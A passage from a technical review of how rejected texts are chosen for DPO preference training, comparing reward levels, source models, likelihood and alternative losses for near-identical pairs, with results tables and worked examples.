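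They also built datasets to separate the effect of the chosen text's quality from the effect of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected texts. With the gap roughly constant, better chosen texts raised the win rate by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. Widening the gap seemed to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the sets with wide gaps also had somewhat better chosen texts. When the chosen texts were identical, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is the best evidence that a wide gap helps mainly because the chosen text is better.

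Pan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Khaki and colleagues (2024), who sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the best answer with either the worst or one picked at random from the rest. The two methods performed about equally well on several tasks.

Another result fits their argument less well. For 10% of the prompts, they sampled eight new answers from the starting model, compared the best of them with the existing chosen text, and used whichever had the higher reward as the chosen text and the other as the rejected text. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, more than it did for any change in the quality of the rejected text. The reported average scores don't show how often the new answer became the rejected text, so the gain could come from the change to the chosen text or to the rejected text.

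### Reward levels within one model's samples

The graded answers came from several sources, so their quality may have varied with their source. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead took both the chosen and the rejected text from the model being trained. It used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one that the researchers had fine-tuned from the base model and one that the developer had instruction-tuned.

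When a developer pairs the best sample with the worst, drawing more samples doesn't always help. With the instruction-tuned Llama, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, even though the best of 400 answers is usually better than the best of 5.

To find the cause, the researchers drew 200 samples per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They picked the samples closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring samples. These seven levels make 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each of the four models on each pair. In the results below, the chosen text is always the highest-scoring sample.

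| Rejected text | Llama, base | Mistral, base | Llama, instruct | Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8% | 15.9% | 43.1% | 33.5% |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1% | 19.6% | 48.1% | 34.2% |
| μ − σ | 18.6% | 17.3% | 47.8% | 31.7% |
| μ | 17.8% | 17.3% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| μ + σ | 17.6% | 16.1% | 38.1% | 23.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6% | 8.0% | 25.9% | 19.8% |

A rejected text at μ − 2σ worked best for all four models. The two Llama models did very slightly better still when the chosen text was at μ + 2σ instead of the maximum.

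With the chosen text held fixed, the instruction-tuned Llama's win rate ranged from 25.9% to 48.1%, so a poor choice of rejected text can remove most of the benefit of a good chosen text. The largest losses came when the two texts were almost equally good. Pan and colleagues may not have tested pairs this close, since even their closest pairs with the best chosen text differed in reward by 1.8 on average. When the rejected text's reward varied between μ − 2σ and μ, the win rates of three of the four models changed by no more than 2.3 points, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' results.

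The rest of the grid partly supports them too. With the instruction-tuned Llama, moving both texts up together while keeping them 2σ apart raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% and then 47.8%. Doubling the gap from there by rejecting a worse text added only 0.4 points. The two base models followed the same pattern, but the instruction-tuned Mistral did not. Its win rate rose from 24.8% to 29.6%, then fell to 26.8%, and doubling the gap added 5.9 points.

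Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results of rejecting the lowest-scoring sample to overfitting. Pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest produced the smallest training loss of the six datasets for which they recorded it, but a lower win rate than rejecting a text at μ − 2σ. They argue that drawing more samples makes the highest and lowest more extreme, so the model can easily tell them apart and soon has little left to learn. Their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but the actual loss contains only changes in the trained model's own log-probabilities. A wide gap in reward therefore flattens the loss only if the trained model's probabilities also move apart. Another possibility is that the very lowest samples are often broken answers, such as ones that stop halfway, and the model learns little from them about improving a complete answer.

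The researchers also tried levels of μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, which gave about the same results as the lowest sample. This is only weak additional evidence, because 200 samples from a normal distribution usually include none below μ − 3σ, so the sample closest to either level would often be the lowest one.

The paper's practical recipe is to choose the sample with the highest reward overall and reject the lowest of 5 random samples. The lowest of five normally distributed rewards is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, which is closer to μ − σ than to μ − 2σ, but the table suggests this does little harm. With this recipe, win rates generally rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200. Only the chosen texts improved as samples were added, so the gain is further evidence that their quality matters.

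### Rejected solutions from smaller models

A developer can also change which model writes the rejected text. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A common method uses the teacher's answer as the chosen text and the student's own as the rejected text, on the theory that a student learns most from its own mistakes.

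The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the largest of which are well above the usual size for this subject. Each student first learned to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 programming problems. The researchers then trained it with DPO on 24,248 other problems. The chosen text was a GPT-4o solution that passed the problem's unit tests, and the rejected text was a solution that failed at least one. For each student, only the rejected solutions varied.

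The scores below are the percentage of sampled solutions that passed, with four samples for each of 5,000 new problems. "Fine-tuning" means training the model further to imitate the same chosen solutions, with no rejected texts.

| Student | Fine-tuning | Rejects from smaller Qwen models | Rejects from the original student | Rejects from the student after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
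| 14B | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

Every smaller model provided better rejected texts than the original student, using between 1% and 50% as much compute. For the three smaller students, the source of the rejected texts determined whether DPO was better or worse than fine-tuning alone. The chosen texts were identical, so their quality can't explain the difference.

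The advantage of a smaller model's rejects over the original student's shrank from about 4 points for the 7B student to less than 2 for the 32B and 72B students. No single size was best for the model that wrote the rejects. The advantage also depended on how the researchers tested the students. When the 72B student gave only its most probable solution to each problem, it solved 68.3% after training on the original student's rejects and at most 68.6% after training on a smaller model's. In mathematics, rejects from the best smaller model again beat the student's own at every student size, but those from some smaller models did not.

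An example from the paper suggests why a student's near misses may teach it less. Suppose the chosen program correctly returns the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number but never anything below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative. A pair with the first wrong program teaches the student to look for the largest number. In a pair with the second, both programs look for the largest number, so that part cancels and the pair teaches only that the result may be negative. This is useful if the student makes that mistake, but it does not reinforce looking for the largest number.

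Cai and colleagues tested which properties of the rejected texts mattered by removing them step by step. With wrong solutions to the right problem as rejects, the 72B student scored 67.5. Wrong solutions to *other* problems, with the function renamed to match, gave 66.4. Shuffling the tokens of these mismatched solutions lowered the score to 65.7, and gibberish of the same length gave 65.2, about the same as fine-tuning alone. Mismatched solutions provided more than half of the gain over fine-tuning at every model size, and all of it for the 7B student. A good part of what the students learned from DPO was therefore not about the error in any particular solution.

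### The reference model's likelihood

The smaller models' solutions were usually less probable under the reference model than the student's own. For each student, the average log-probability per token of a source's rejected texts had a correlation of between −0.75 and −0.97 with the score after training, so sources with more probable texts tended to produce students with lower scores. Each correlation is based on only five to eight sources, which also differ in many other ways.

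A controlled test with the 14B student removed some of these differences. Each source wrote eight candidates per problem, and the researchers selected one candidate by each of three methods: favouring improbable texts, choosing at random, and favouring probable texts. They kept a problem only if all three selections ran to completion, passed the same fraction of unit tests, and differed in length by at most 32 tokens. This left the same 20,136 problems for every source.

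| Source of rejects | Improbable texts | Random | Probable texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 63.3 | 63.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 63.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 62.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Original 14B student | 59.9 | 59.4 | 59.5 |

For every source, students trained on improbable texts scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than those trained on probable ones. Neither length nor the share of tests passed can explain this. But likelihood explains only a small part of the difference between sources. The improbable selections from the 14B model and the random selections from the 3B model had the same average log-probability per token, −0.363, yet the students trained on them scored 59.9 and 62.9 respectively.

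Likelihood displacement doesn't explain the difference either. On 512 fixed problems, the log-probability of the chosen solution fell by an average of 10.2 when the rejects came from the 3B model and by 6.8 when they came from the 14B student after imitation. Yet the 3B model's rejects produced the better student.

### Learning from two weak texts

Geng and colleagues propose a "delta learning hypothesis", under which the difference in quality between two texts can be enough to improve a model even when both are worse than its own answers. If the chosen text sets a limit on what DPO can achieve, the model should gain nothing from such pairs.

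In one test, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen texts lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, training the same 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised the average to 64.3, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. These gains are small, but the drop after the reversal shows that the direction of the preference mattered.

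The gains were larger with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model that Pan and colleagues used. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 59.3 when the researchers trained it to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B to answers by the 0.5B version, even though the 1.5B model itself averages only 45.8. Pairs from the 3B and 1.5B versions matched the Tülu 3 data overall and gave a higher AlpacaEval win rate (36.1% against 32.8%), although GPT-4o had rated the chosen texts in the Tülu 3 data higher (4.44 out of 5 against 3.98).

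Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. It answers yes or no according to which side of a plane a point lies on, so a list of numbers giving the plane's direction describes it completely. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between this direction and the correct one. Let the correct direction be (1, 0, 0), so that the other two coordinates represent errors:

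```
student          (0.80, 0.60, 0.00)    80% accurate
better teacher   (0.60, 0.00, 0.80)    70% accurate
weaker teacher   (0.28, 0.00, 0.96)    59% accurate
difference       (0.32, 0.00, −0.16)
student + diff.  (1.12, 0.60, −0.16)   84% accurate
```

Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves it along the difference between the teachers. Most of their shared error cancels, and the student ends up more accurate than either teacher. But if the better teacher has the same kind of error as the student, with the direction (0.60, 0.80, 0.00), the same calculation lowers the student's accuracy to 69%. The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random, and random errors rarely line up with the student's when there are many dimensions. This assumption is less safe for real language models, which learn from overlapping data and may well share errors.

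The quality of the chosen text still matters under this hypothesis, but only up to a point. The researchers made 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of seven sizes, always preferring the larger model's answers. Performance increased with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected texts until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen texts stopped helping much once they were about as good as the answers of the starting model, Tülu. Training on the two datasets that preferred the 72B model's answers to the 32B or 14B model's did harm. Their chosen texts came from the strongest model, but their rejected texts were also much better than Tülu's own answers, and both chosen and rejected texts became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

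These results contradict the idea that DPO cannot take a model beyond its chosen texts. They conflict less clearly with the finding that better chosen texts help. Some of the chosen texts in Pan and colleagues' experiments may have been worse than the starting model's own answers, and both teams find that quality matters in that range. The teams also measured success differently. With the gap held constant, better chosen texts raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7 to 9 points, but raised scores on three other benchmarks by only 0.7 to 3.1. An average over 11 benchmarks might not show much of such a gain.

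Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the hypothesis to step-by-step reasoning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. The rejected solutions always came from the same 3-billion-parameter model, while the chosen solutions came from increasingly capable models. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, while scores in programming and science rose. Better chosen solutions also widened the gap in quality between chosen and rejected solutions, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen solutions' quality.

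Lee and colleagues also tested whether the final answers had to be right. Every combination of correct and incorrect solutions they tried raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when incorrect solutions were preferred to correct ones. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the answer. But all of these solutions came from one model, and ruling out a general benefit of further training would require a control with randomly ordered pairs. On science questions, the correctness of the rejected solution mattered slightly more than that of the chosen one, though the effect was only about half a point.

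### Reward level, source, likelihood and wording

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from conflating different properties of the rejected text. Pan and colleagues varied its reward over a moderate range and found a small effect. Xiao and colleagues varied reward over a wider range and found large losses at both ends. Cai and colleagues compared wrong solutions from different sources, then compared solutions that passed the same share of tests but differed in likelihood. The source of the rejected text could have a strong effect even if its reward has a weak one.

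The results conflict on whether a model's own answers make good rejected texts. They worked well for Xiao and colleagues, but in Cai and colleagues' programming tests they worked worse than answers from any smaller Qwen model. One difference is that the chosen texts in the first study also came from the model being trained, while those in the second came from GPT-4o. When the chosen texts come from another model, rejecting the trained model's own answers also penalizes its style, as may have happened with the "Stronger Preferred" dataset. This can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller models' solutions also differed in style from GPT-4o's and still worked. The tasks differed too, with a language model judging general answers in the first study and unit tests checking programs in the second.

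It is also unclear how the findings on reward and likelihood fit together. Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring of 200 samples made a poor rejected text, but the reselection experiment suggests that it should make a good one if it is usually improbable. Measuring the likelihood of samples at each reward level would show whether the two results conflict.

None of these experiments varied how similar the chosen and rejected texts were in wording while holding their other properties fixed. Huang and Goyal's DCRM, a measure that combines the difference in wording with the difference in reward, addresses this gap more directly.

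## Whether a different loss makes near negatives safe

Most of the evidence against near-identical negatives comes from training with DPO. If the DPO loss causes the harm, a developer can keep the pairs and change the loss. But a new loss can't help much if the harm comes from doubtful labels or from pairs that contain too little to learn.

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the DPO loss. To compare them, write the training step for one pair as

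```
a · ∇ log π(chosen | x) − b · ∇ log π(rejected | x)
```

where a is the strength of the upward push on the chosen text and b the strength of the downward push on the rejected one. In DPO, a and b both equal βw, and w starts at one half. Rearranging the step gives

```
(a − b) · ∇ log π(chosen | x)  +  b · [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ]
```

A loss that raises the probability of the chosen text more strongly than it lowers that of the rejected text amounts to a DPO step plus some ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen text.

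### A likelihood term on the chosen text

The simplest repair adds −α log π(chosen | x) to the DPO loss. This raises a from βw to βw + α and leaves b unchanged. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that with common settings (β = 0.1 and α = 1), the added push is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own. It also stays constant while w shrinks, so late in training the updates almost entirely imitate the chosen answers. When they trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, this loss drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 100%, far from the reference model.

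In a near-identical pair, imitating the chosen text also makes the rejected text more likely, because the two share most of their words. With g⁺ and g⁻ as before, a small fine-tuning step on the chosen text raises its log-probability in proportion to g⁺·g⁺ and that of the rejected text in proportion to g⁺·g⁻. DPO displaces the chosen text exactly when g⁺·g⁻ is the larger of the two, and in that case imitation raises the rejected text's log-probability faster than the chosen text's. The likelihood term then prevents displacement but works against the preference, at least for small steps.

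DPO-Positive differs from DPO only when the chosen text is less probable than it was under the reference model. In that case, it multiplies a, the chosen text's log-probability minus its log-probability under the reference model, by 1 + λ, where λ is a positive constant. This change tends to keep the chosen text near its starting probability without raising it much.

### APO-zero and APO-down

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had a different concern. The chosen text is better than the rejected one, but it may be worse than what the model already writes. If chosen texts deserve 8 out of 10, rejected texts 6 and the model's own answers 9, making the chosen texts more likely could make the model worse. In UltraFeedback, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers. The researchers therefore designed one loss for chosen texts that are better than the model's own and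 another for chosen texts that are worse. With r(y) = β · change(y), the losses are

```
APO-zero = −σ( r(chosen) ) + σ( r(rejected) )
APO-down =  σ( r(chosen) ) − σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )
```

In APO-zero, each text has its own weight, which depends only on how far that text has moved:

```
a = β · δ( r(chosen) )       b = β · δ( r(rejected) )       δ(z) = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))
```

The function δ peaks at one quarter when its input is zero, so both weights start at β/4 and the first step is exactly half a DPO step. It affects a near-identical pair in the same way as a DPO step, including any displacement. APO-zero fixes the direction of each push, but the two pushes can still interfere with each other.

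The two losses differ later in training. With β at 0.1, suppose the log-probability of the chosen text rises by 5 and that of the rejected text falls by 5. The DPO loss is then 0.31, the same as if the chosen text had fallen by 10 and the rejected text by 20. The APO-zero loss is −0.24 in the first case and −0.15, which is worse, in the second. It can't go below −0.5 unless the chosen text is more likely than at the start. But the upward push on the chosen text weakens as its probability moves away from the starting value in either direction, so the push does little to raise a chosen text that has already fallen a long way.

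APO-down starts with a at zero and b at β/4. Its first step only lowers the probability of the rejected text, which will usually lower the probability of a near-identical chosen text too. That is suitable when the chosen text is worse than the model's own answers, but not when it is a correct sentence that a grammar corrector should learn to write.

In the CLAIR experiment, minimal revisions beat on-policy pairs at the best checkpoint only with APO-zero, but those revisions were far from near-identical.

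### Limiting the pull of the rejected text

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO, which replaces the rejected text's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values:

```
mix  = λ · π(rejected | x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(rejected | x)
loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen | x) / mix ) − log( π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) ] )
```

The push on the chosen text is still βw, but the push on the rejected text is βw times the share of the mixture that comes from the current model. With λ at one half, this share starts at one half and drops to one eleventh once the rejected text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. Lowering the rejected text's probability further then reduces the loss only a little.

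This also limits how far the chosen text's probability can fall. The loss for a pair can fall only if the ratio of π(chosen | x) to the mixture rises, and the mixture can't drop below 1 − λ times the rejected text's original probability. The chosen text therefore keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, or half of it when λ is one half. The proof covers a single pair whose loss falls at every step. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss for one pair rises, so the guarantee doesn't cover that pair.

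On IFEval, a test of instruction following with 541 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.7 with DPO, 73.5 with the likelihood term and 74.3 with Bounded DPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 25.3, 26.0 and 27.2, respectively. The researchers ran each setting once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They also did not sort the pairs by how similar the chosen and rejected texts were.

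### Adaptive rejection in translation

Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *X-ALMA*, designed a loss specifically for texts that differ by a few words. Their 13-billion-parameter model translates between English and 49 other languages. The rejected text was the model's own translation, and the chosen text was either a reference translation or GPT-4o's revision of the model's attempt. They describe a problem they call over-rejection, in which training against the rejected translation also drives the model away from most of the chosen one. Their loss weakens the push on the rejected text when the two are similar:

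```
z    = | log π(chosen | x) / length(chosen) − log π(rejected | x) / length(rejected) |
τ    = min( e^(1.5 z) − 1,  1 )
loss = −log σ( β log π(chosen | x) − τ β log π(rejected | x) ) − log π(chosen | x)
```

Suppose two 20-token translations differ in one word. The model gives that word a probability of 0.5 in the chosen translation and 0.3 in the rejected one, and gives the other tokens the same probabilities in both. Then z is about 0.026 and τ about 0.04, so the loss removes 96% of the push on the rejected text. Training is then mostly fine-tuning on the chosen translation.

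Similarity here depends on likelihood, not wording, so two completely different translations with the same average log-probability get a τ of zero. In the eight-word grammar example, if a model gave "on" a probability of 0.9 and "in" 0.001, z would be about 0.85, which is enough for full rejection even though the texts differ by only one word.

The table shows results for translation from English into six languages, including Finnish, Japanese and Korean. BLEU measures overlap in wording with a reference translation, and COMET-22 is a learned quality score.

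| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.5 | 90.1 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 23.5 | 90.2 |
| The same loss as X-ALMA, with τ fixed at 1 | 22.2 | 90.2 |
| X-ALMA (adaptive τ) | 27.8 | 90.6 |

Plain DPO severely reduced the model's translation quality. Adding a likelihood term was enough to restore the quality score. The adaptive weight added only 0.4 points to that score but had a larger effect on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Xu and colleagues interpret the other methods' lower BLEU as a drift in style that occasionally causes errors, since many of the reworded translations were accurate. A model trained mostly to imitate reference translations would be expected to score well on BLEU.

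### Losses from other divergences

DPO's penalty for drift from the reference model is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* considers a wider family of penalties, each defined by a function f of the ratio t between a text's current and original probabilities. The loss becomes

```
loss = −log σ( β · [ f′(t_chosen) − f′(t_rejected) ] )
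```

where f′ is the derivative of f. DPO uses f(t) = t log t. The paper derives two conditions. For the loss to follow from the penalized goal, f′(t) must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero. To resist displacement, f must have its lowest point at t = 1 or above. The second condition arises because the loss contains only the texts in the data, so it fits equally well with a penalty that ignores every other text. Under that weaker penalty, if some unseen text has at least as high a reward, the best solution leaves both texts in the pair at or below the value of t where f is lowest. For DPO, this is 1/e, or 37% of their original probability.

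The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. Each text's push is βw · (1 − log t) / t. At the start t is 1 for both texts, so the first step is again the same as DPO's. If the rejected text then falls further than the chosen one, it gets the stronger push, which seems worse for a near-identical pair. But the score gap also grows much faster than in DPO. With β at 0.01, once the chosen text's log-probability has fallen by 6 and the rejected text's by 7, w is still almost one half in DPO but practically zero in SquaredPO, so SquaredPO has effectively stopped training on the pair. SquaredPO also stops pushing the chosen text up once it is e (about 2.7) times as likely as at the start.

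The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries. After one, two and four passes through the data, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% of the time. For SquaredPO, the figures were 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved the model. The chosen summaries still became less probable under SquaredPO, though less so than under DPO. The second condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but the paper doesn't prove that it is sufficient.

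### The first step on a near-identical pair

Suppose g⁺·g⁺ is 10, g⁺·g⁻ is 11 and g⁻·g⁻ is 14, so that DPO lowers the probability of both texts. The table shows the first step on each loss, with β = 0.1. The last two columns give the change in each text's log-probability, up to a constant factor.

| Loss | a | b | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, SquaredPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
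| DPO with a likelihood term (α = 1) | 1.05 | 0.05 | +9.95 | +10.85 |
| APO-zero | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.075 |
| APO-down | 0 | 0.025 | −0.275 | −0.35 |
| Bounded DPO (λ = ½) | 0.05 | 0.025 | +0.225 | +0.20 |
| Adaptive rejection (τ = 0.04) | about 1.1 | under 0.01 | about +11 | about +12 |

None of these losses both raises the likelihood of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. To do both, a would have to be between 1.10 and 1.27 times b. This range narrows as the two gradients become more alike, and disappears when they point in the same direction. The losses with the most imitation even raise the likelihood of the rejected text more than that of the chosen text. Later steps will differ, but changing the balance between the two pushes doesn't by itself separate texts that the model treats as nearly the same.

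### Fine-tuning on the hard pairs

A developer can also use a different loss for each kind of pair. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, define a pair's difficulty by the gap between its answers' ratings, so a pair with a small gap counts as hard even if the two answers are worded very differently. In UltraFeedback, about half the pairs have a gap below 1.

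They first split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates on AlpacaEval fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. Training on the hard pairs also reduced the loss more slowly and separated the chosen from the rejected answers less.

Their method keeps the hard pairs but discards their rejected texts. It sorts the data from easy to hard, trains with DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then fine-tunes on the chosen texts of the remaining 7,387 pairs. In the terms used above, b is zero for a hard pair. Label errors also do less harm, because imitating the slightly worse of two almost equally good answers does little damage, whereas DPO would push the model away from the better one.

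The AlpacaEval columns give the length-adjusted win rate, then the raw win rate. SelectiveDPO is an earlier method that drops hard pairs, using a different measure of difficulty.

| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Mistral: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 / 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.1 / 4.7 | 10.0 |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9 / 30.4 | 20.5 | 3.9 / 5.5 | 10.2 |
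| DPO, then fine-tuning on hard pairs | 14.4 / 36.7 | 16.6 | 7.7 / 6.7 | 10.2 |

Llama gained a lot on AlpacaEval, but its Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4 points. The method is also sensitive to which pairs it assigns to fine-tuning. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama's adjusted win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, below plain DPO. Swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest lowered it to 8.7%. Fine-tuning on all the chosen answers, without DPO, lowered Llama's win rate from 3.7% before training to 0.3%. UltraFeedback's chosen answers are evidently poor examples to imitate, which is a problem for any loss that relies on imitation.

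Pang and colleagues also applied other fixes to the whole dataset. Llama's adjusted win rate was 4.3% with an added likelihood term and 4.5% with DPO-Positive, both less than half of plain DPO's. Filtering by CHES score, which had worked well for refusals, gave at most 8.1%. The first two results conflict with those of Cho and colleagues, who found that the likelihood term and DPO-Positive gave small gains on IFEval.

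The experiment provides little evidence about near-identical wording. When the researchers sorted pairs by the distance between the answers' embeddings, which reflects meaning, the adjusted win rate was 8.8%, slightly worse than plain DPO. That run also used a tenth of the usual learning rate, so it isn't a fair test. Pairs with small rating gaps tended to be further apart in meaning.

### Testing random changes to the model

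*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* avoids computing a gradient for difficult pairs. It uses yet another definition of difficulty, counting a pair as difficult if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two texts differ by no more than 3. It uses ordinary DPO for the other pairs. For the difficult pairs, the method tries 1,600 or more small random changes to the model's output layer. A change succeeds if it makes the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely. The method combines the successes and failures into one update direction and keeps only its largest entries, about 1% of the layer's weights. It skips the update if too few changes succeeded.

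This test is stricter than the DPO loss, which can improve while both texts become less likely. In one trial with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen text's log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected text's fell from −47.41 to −47.52.

Dropping the difficult pairs had little effect on DPO's results. Adding the new method on only 100 of those pairs raised the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 32.6% to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 24.1% to 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Mistral figure matches the best of five runs, which averaged 25.0%, so the typical gain was under 1 point. Mistral's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

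It is also unclear how much the search itself contributes. The method changes only the output layer, and Razin and colleagues proved that DPO cannot displace one-token answers in that case. Running ordinary DPO on the same pairs, also changing only the output layer, would show whether the random search is necessary.

### Damage with a stable chosen text

A loss can keep the probability of the chosen text from falling and still damage the model. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks about company filings. The loss was a version of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token, plus a likelihood term on the chosen text (also called a retention term). Of the 647 pairs, 200 were near-identical tool calls in which the rejected text had the right arguments but named the wrong tool. In the other 447, the chosen text was a long analysis and the rejected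 text was a shortened version without its figures and dates.

Over eight runs, the average reward of the chosen texts (β times the change in log-probability per token) stayed between −0.07 and +0.05. The gap between chosen and rejected texts grew to about 7, and at least 96% of it came from the rejected texts becoming less likely. Accuracy at extracting facts from filings hardly changed (97.5% before, 97.0% after), but accuracy at writing tool calls fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. On a third task, assigning a query to one of five categories, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, and the model often invented categories that weren't on the list. No preference pair covered this task, so monitoring the chosen texts would not have revealed the problem.

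Of the 45 new tool-call errors across the runs, only 7 were in the choice of tool, which is what the near-identical pairs taught. In 35, the model chose the right tool but gave the wrong stock symbol for the company. The symbol is one of the arguments, which follow the tool name and were the same in both texts of each pair. These errors fit the earlier analysis of shared endings, but the 447 other pairs could also have caused them. Yuan didn't train on the two kinds of pair separately or without the retention term, so the cause is unknown.

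### Unintended differences under any loss

None of these losses contains information about which differences a developer meant to teach. In the log-linear model described earlier, one training step changes the feature weights by

```
(a − b) · (features of chosen − model's average features)  +  b · (features of chosen − features of rejected)
```

The second term multiplies intended and unintended differences by the same b. If the chosen texts are always more formal, lowering b slows the learning of formality and of the intended lesson equally.

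The first term adds a new problem, because features that both texts share cancel in DPO but not in imitation. In the headings experiment by Geng and colleagues, fine-tuning on texts with three headings reduced the number of headings the model used, while DPO left it almost unchanged when both texts had three. A loss with a strong likelihood term would therefore teach the model to copy the shared style of its pairs, even if that style is unwanted.

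### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether the loss or the choice of pairs causes the problem, researchers would have to train on the same pairs, sorted by closeness, with several losses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came closest to this when they compared four datasets and five training methods, but their datasets differed in who wrote the texts as well as in closeness. A comparison on ordinary mixed data could hide a benefit limited to near pairs. Yuan cites one such comparison, by Li (2026), in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests.

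A cleaner design would keep one chosen text per prompt and give every rejected text the same known error, such as "in Monday". The rest of the rejected text would range from an exact copy of the chosen text to a complete paraphrase of equal quality and length. This would keep the labels certain and the gap in quality constant. Researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each loss and also fine-tune a model on the chosen texts alone. They would measure how often each model makes the target error, the probability it gives the chosen text and its performance on unrelated tasks. A second set of pairs, with a deliberate difference in style between chosen and rejected texts, would test whether any loss reduces unintended learning.

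If the DPO loss causes the problem, models trained on near pairs should do worse than models trained on distant ones under DPO but not under the repaired losses. If they do worse under every loss, the cause is the pairs themselves. And if the repaired losses only match fine-tuning on the chosen texts, near negatives are safe under those losses because they add nothing to what the model learns.

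## Whether edit distance finds the right negatives

A developer has to choose a rejected text whatever the loss function. Sampling several answers to each prompt gives many candidates. Edit distance finds the candidate closest to the chosen text with little compute, but it measures only wording, so the developer also needs some measure of quality.

### The selection procedure

The usual procedure has four steps:

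1. Sample several candidates for a prompt and score each one, preferably more than once.
2. Take the best candidate as the chosen text.
3. Discard every candidate that is not reliably worse than the chosen text.
4. Reject the remaining candidate with the smallest edit distance to the chosen text. If none remain, drop the prompt.

Suppose a judge scores each output of the grammar corrector five times on a scale from 1 to 10, and each average has a standard error of 0.3. The chosen text, "The committee agreed to the plan on Monday", averages 9.0. Under a one-sided test at the 5% level, a candidate is reliably worse if its average is more than about 0.8 lower.

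| Candidate | Word-level distance | Average score | Reliably worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The committee agreed the plan on Monday" | 1 | 8.8 | No |
| "The committee agrees to the plan on Monday" | 1 | 6.0 | Yes |
| "The committee have agreed to a plan on Monday" | 2 | 5.5 | Yes |
| "On Monday everyone was happy with the decision" | 8 | 2.0 | Yes |

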